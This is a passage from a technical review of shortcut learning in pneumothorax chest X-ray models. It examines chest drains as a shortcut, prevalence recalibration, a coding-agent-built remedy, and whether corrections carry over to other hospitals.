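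The best clinical evidence comes from the Munich comparison described earlier. When Rueckel and colleagues had outlines for all positive training images, the gap between drained and undrained cases shrank by more than half and the AUC rose in both groups. The drawback is that someone has to draw every outline. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* reports that hand-annotated X-rays of patients lying down helped another system stop mistaking drains for pneumothorax, but gives no separate figure for this effect.

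In *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, Parmar and colleagues (2022) tested methods that restrict a model to the abnormal region of a medical image. These methods did no better than ordinary training, because parts of the background also contained useful information. Broader masks that covered all the relevant regions improved results on images from other sources, but they beat ordinary training only when the model also had more training data. Miao and colleagues' better results with the loose mask are consistent with this finding.

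### Correcting the finished model's output

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen) treats the drain shortcut as an error in the model's probabilities. An ordinary model learns that pneumothorax is common among patients with a drain and rare among the others, and raises or lowers its scores accordingly. The correction removes this adjustment, leaving a score based on the evidence from the lung.

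Let r be the model's probability for a patient, π_g the prevalence of pneumothorax in the patient's group (with or without a drain) in the training data, and π* a reference prevalence that is the same for both groups. The corrected probability is

f(r) = (π*/π_g) r / [(π*/π_g) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π_g))(1 − r)].

In the odds calculation, pneumothorax has a prevalence of 0.75 among patients with a drain and 0.25 among those without. Take a reference prevalence of 0.5 and two equally suspicious lungs:

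- With a drain, r is 0.86, or odds of 6. The formula divides the odds by 3, which gives 2, a probability of 0.67.
- Without a drain, r is 0.40, or odds of 2/3. The formula multiplies the odds by 3, which also gives 2, a probability of 0.67.

The choice of reference prevalence, π*, doesn't change how the model ranks patients, but it changes the probabilities a doctor sees. With π* set to 5%, the same suspicious lung would have a probability of disease of about 10%.

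A real model's scores may not fit the formula exactly, so Kina and Petersen fitted separate calibration curves for patients with and without a drain, using validation images weighted so that positive and negative cases count equally. They also tested a version that penalises the model during training if its average score differs between patients with and without a drain. The difference is calculated separately for patients with and without pneumothorax.

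The trial used 2,307 training images from CheXpert and 8,460 from SIIM-ACR, a competition dataset that includes outlines of each pneumothorax. In both training sets, 75% of patients with pneumothorax had a drain, while most patients without pneumothorax did not. Each dataset also had 100 test images, split evenly among the four combinations of drain and disease.

The table gives results for CheXpert. "Agree" compares drained patients who have pneumothorax with undrained patients who do not, and "disagree" compares undrained patients who have it with drained patients who do not. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two AUCs, which is low if either is low.

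| Model | Training or correction | AUC, agree | AUC, disagree | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121-layer network | None | 0.995 | 0.226 | 0.37 |
| 121-layer network | Last layer retrained on balanced data | 0.806 | 0.452 | 0.56 |
| 121-layer network | Penalty for features that reveal the drain (CDAN) | 0.691 | 0.675 | 0.68 |
| 121-layer network | Recalibrated output | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
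| MedSigLIP | None | 0.893 | 0.568 | 0.69 |
| MedSigLIP | Recalibrated output | 0.757 | 0.874 | 0.81 |
| MedImageInsight | None | 0.898 | 0.642 | 0.75 |
| MedImageInsight | Recalibrated output | 0.730 | 0.893 | 0.80 |
| MedImageInsight | Penalty on average scores | 0.773 | 0.890 | 0.83 |

The uncorrected 121-layer network behaved much like the ideal model in the odds calculation. That model ranks every drained patient above every undrained one, so its AUCs here would be 1 and 0. Correcting the network's output raised the AUC for the misleading cases from 0.226 to 0.73. The network must therefore have learned useful features besides the drain, which its uncorrected output obscured. On SIIM-ACR, the uncorrected AUCs were 0.991 and 0.496. Recalibration again gave the best harmonic mean, ahead of Saab and colleagues' method based on location labels.

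Kina and Petersen write that recalibration raised both AUCs to 0.73, but the AUC for agreeing pairs fell to that value from 0.995. On test images with the same mix of drains and disease as the training data, about 56% of pairs agree and 6% disagree, so recalibration would lower the overall AUC by about 0.12.

In the remaining pairs, either both patients have a drain or neither does, and recalibration normally leaves their order unchanged. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain, recalibration would correct the probabilities without making the model any better at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones.

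For the two foundation models, the correction seems to have gone too far. If it had fitted the test images, the average difference in score between patients with and without pneumothorax would be the same in both comparisons, and the AUCs would probably be similar. Instead, both models did much better when the patients with pneumothorax had no drain and those without it had one, which suggests that a drain now lowered their pneumothorax scores. The lead over CDAN could also be chance, because with only 25 patients on each side of a comparison, an AUC of 0.73 has a margin of error of about ±0.14.

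Recalibration also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Kina and Petersen trained a drain detector on manual labels and kept only the CheXpert images with the highest and lowest scores, roughly a fifth of the total if the scores were distributed as in their validation data. A hospital can't discard the images with uncertain scores in between. If the detector gave a false positive for the untreated patient above, the formula would reduce the probability from 0.40 to 0.18 instead of raising it to 0.67.

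### A drain remedy built by a coding agent

In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) tested whether a clinician could get such a remedy by asking for it in plain language. The clinician asked for a pneumothorax model for ChestX-ray14 that did not depend on chest drains. A coding agent based on the language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the software, trained the model and revised it over up to 30 rounds, keeping a change only if it improved the chosen validation score. The agent had no access to the test images.

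ChestX-ray14 lacks complete drain labels, so the agent proposed training a drain detector on labels that Cheplygina and colleagues had made by hand. It then used the detector's output to balance the training images across the four combinations of drain and disease. It also penalised the model for features that revealed the drain and added two general measures against overfitting.

| Result on ChestX-ray14 test images | Without the drain remedy | With it |
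|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation used to measure dependence on drains | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Share of false alarms that occurred in images with a drain | 40% | 19% |
| Share of missed cases that occurred in images without a drain | 84% | 32% |

If drains played no role, 16% of false alarms would occur in images with a drain, so the second figure is close to the expected share. The new model's sensitivity was 60% overall, 68% without a drain and 55% with one, which implies that about 38% of the pneumothorax images had no drain. If drains played no role, the same share of missed cases would have no drain. Untreated patients were therefore heavily overrepresented among the original model's missed cases, and treated patients were slightly overrepresented among the new model's.

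The AUC among images without a drain also rose in every test cohort, including from 0.873 to 0.963 on the Vietnamese VinDr-CXR images and from 0.701 to 0.898 at a hospital in Nagoya. It rose from 0.817 to 0.861 on SIIM-ACR, but this was not an external test, because those images come from ChestX-ray14. Drains can't help a model in these comparisons, so the new model must be better at using other features, an improvement that recalibration alone could not have produced.

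The agent combined several measures, so the trial doesn't show how much balancing contributed. Another weakness is that the same detector supplied the drain labels for training and testing. It was 97.1% accurate on held-out hand-labelled images, but those all showed pneumothorax. The expected 16% suggests that it labelled roughly that share of the test patients without pneumothorax as having drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* used another detector trained on the same hand-made labels. That detector reported drains in 46% of such patients in a test set of the same size, apparently the same set, so at least one of the detectors must be badly wrong for these patients.

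The agent also wrote instructions for users, in which it recommended a threshold that limits false alarms. It reasoned that a missed pneumothorax does more harm than a false alarm, but that is a reason to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cases. A clinician would need to check such advice as carefully as the model itself.

### Does a correction carry over to other hospitals?

In *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues tried five existing remedies for demographic shortcuts in models for four diseases. They tested the models on the original dataset and at five other hospitals. Remedies could remove performance gaps between groups of patients in the original dataset, but the improvement often did not carry over to the other hospitals. Fairness also traded off against other measures of performance.

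The full version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* cites it and another benchmark for the conclusion that remedies succeed only partly, often reduce overall performance, and vary widely in effect between datasets.

A performance gap between groups can return at a new hospital even if the model no longer uses the shortcut, because the mix of cases may differ. Suppose a corrected model ignores sex and finds 90% of large collapses and 60% of small ones in both men and women. If half the collapses in each group are large at the training hospital, the model finds 75% in each group. If large collapses make up 80% of the cases in men and 20% of those in women at a new hospital, it finds 84% of cases in men and 66% in women.

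Corrections to a model's output seem especially likely to fail at other hospitals, because they depend on how scores are distributed at one hospital. If patients with chest drains at another hospital mostly have fluid around the lung instead of air, the curve fitted for drained patients may no longer apply. Lotter's separate thresholds for each view may not apply there either.

The evidence that remedies work at other hospitals is more encouraging for drains than for demographic shortcuts. Zhao and colleagues' model improved on undrained images at every outside hospital and, according to its own detector, depended less on drains there. Boland and colleagues' student models also kept their performance on MIMIC-CXR, but those images contained no planted noise or squares. The test therefore shows that the student models had learned features of pneumothorax that worked at a second hospital, but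 not whether they would ignore an artefact there.

### When context is legitimate evidence

The trade-offs Yang and colleagues found led them to ask whether removing such shortcuts helps at all. Radiologists also use context when they look harder for a pneumothorax after a colleague has inserted a central line, or judge the size of the heart differently in an AP image. A model without this information could make avoidable mistakes, and Parmar and colleagues found that the background contains useful signals. Kina and Petersen raise a related objection that erasing information about the drain from a network's features may also erase information about the disease.

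Whether contextual cues such as chest drains help depends on what the software is for. A model that counts pneumothorax cases in an archive can reasonably use drains if the archive resembles its training data. Drains don't help software find new cases in an emergency department, because those patients don't have one yet. In a follow-up clinic where every patient has a drain, its presence can't distinguish patients whose lung has re-expanded from the rest.

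The user instructions in Zhao and colleagues' trial make this choice explicit. They recommend the model for emergency patients and for checks after procedures that can puncture a lung, before anyone has inserted a drain, and warn that it is not validated for patients who already have one. This restriction makes the lower sensitivity of 55% in drained patients more acceptable than it would be in a general-purpose product.

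Projection needs different treatment, because a model should use it to interpret the anatomy but not as evidence of disease. Balancing disease across projections during training can separate these two uses, which masking and erasure can't do. The model can still learn how the anatomy changes with the view, but the view alone no longer predicts the disease.

Restricting software to a stated use protects patients only if the hospital follows the restriction. Software connected to the archive may process every chest X-ray, including those of patients with chest drains, for whom Hillis and colleagues found many false alarms. A hospital could use a separate drain detector to exclude these patients from the alert, much as Graf and colleagues did in their search for missed diagnoses. The drain would then affect the result through a rule that staff can see and test, but the alert could still be suppressed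 for an untreated patient if the detector wrongly found a drain.
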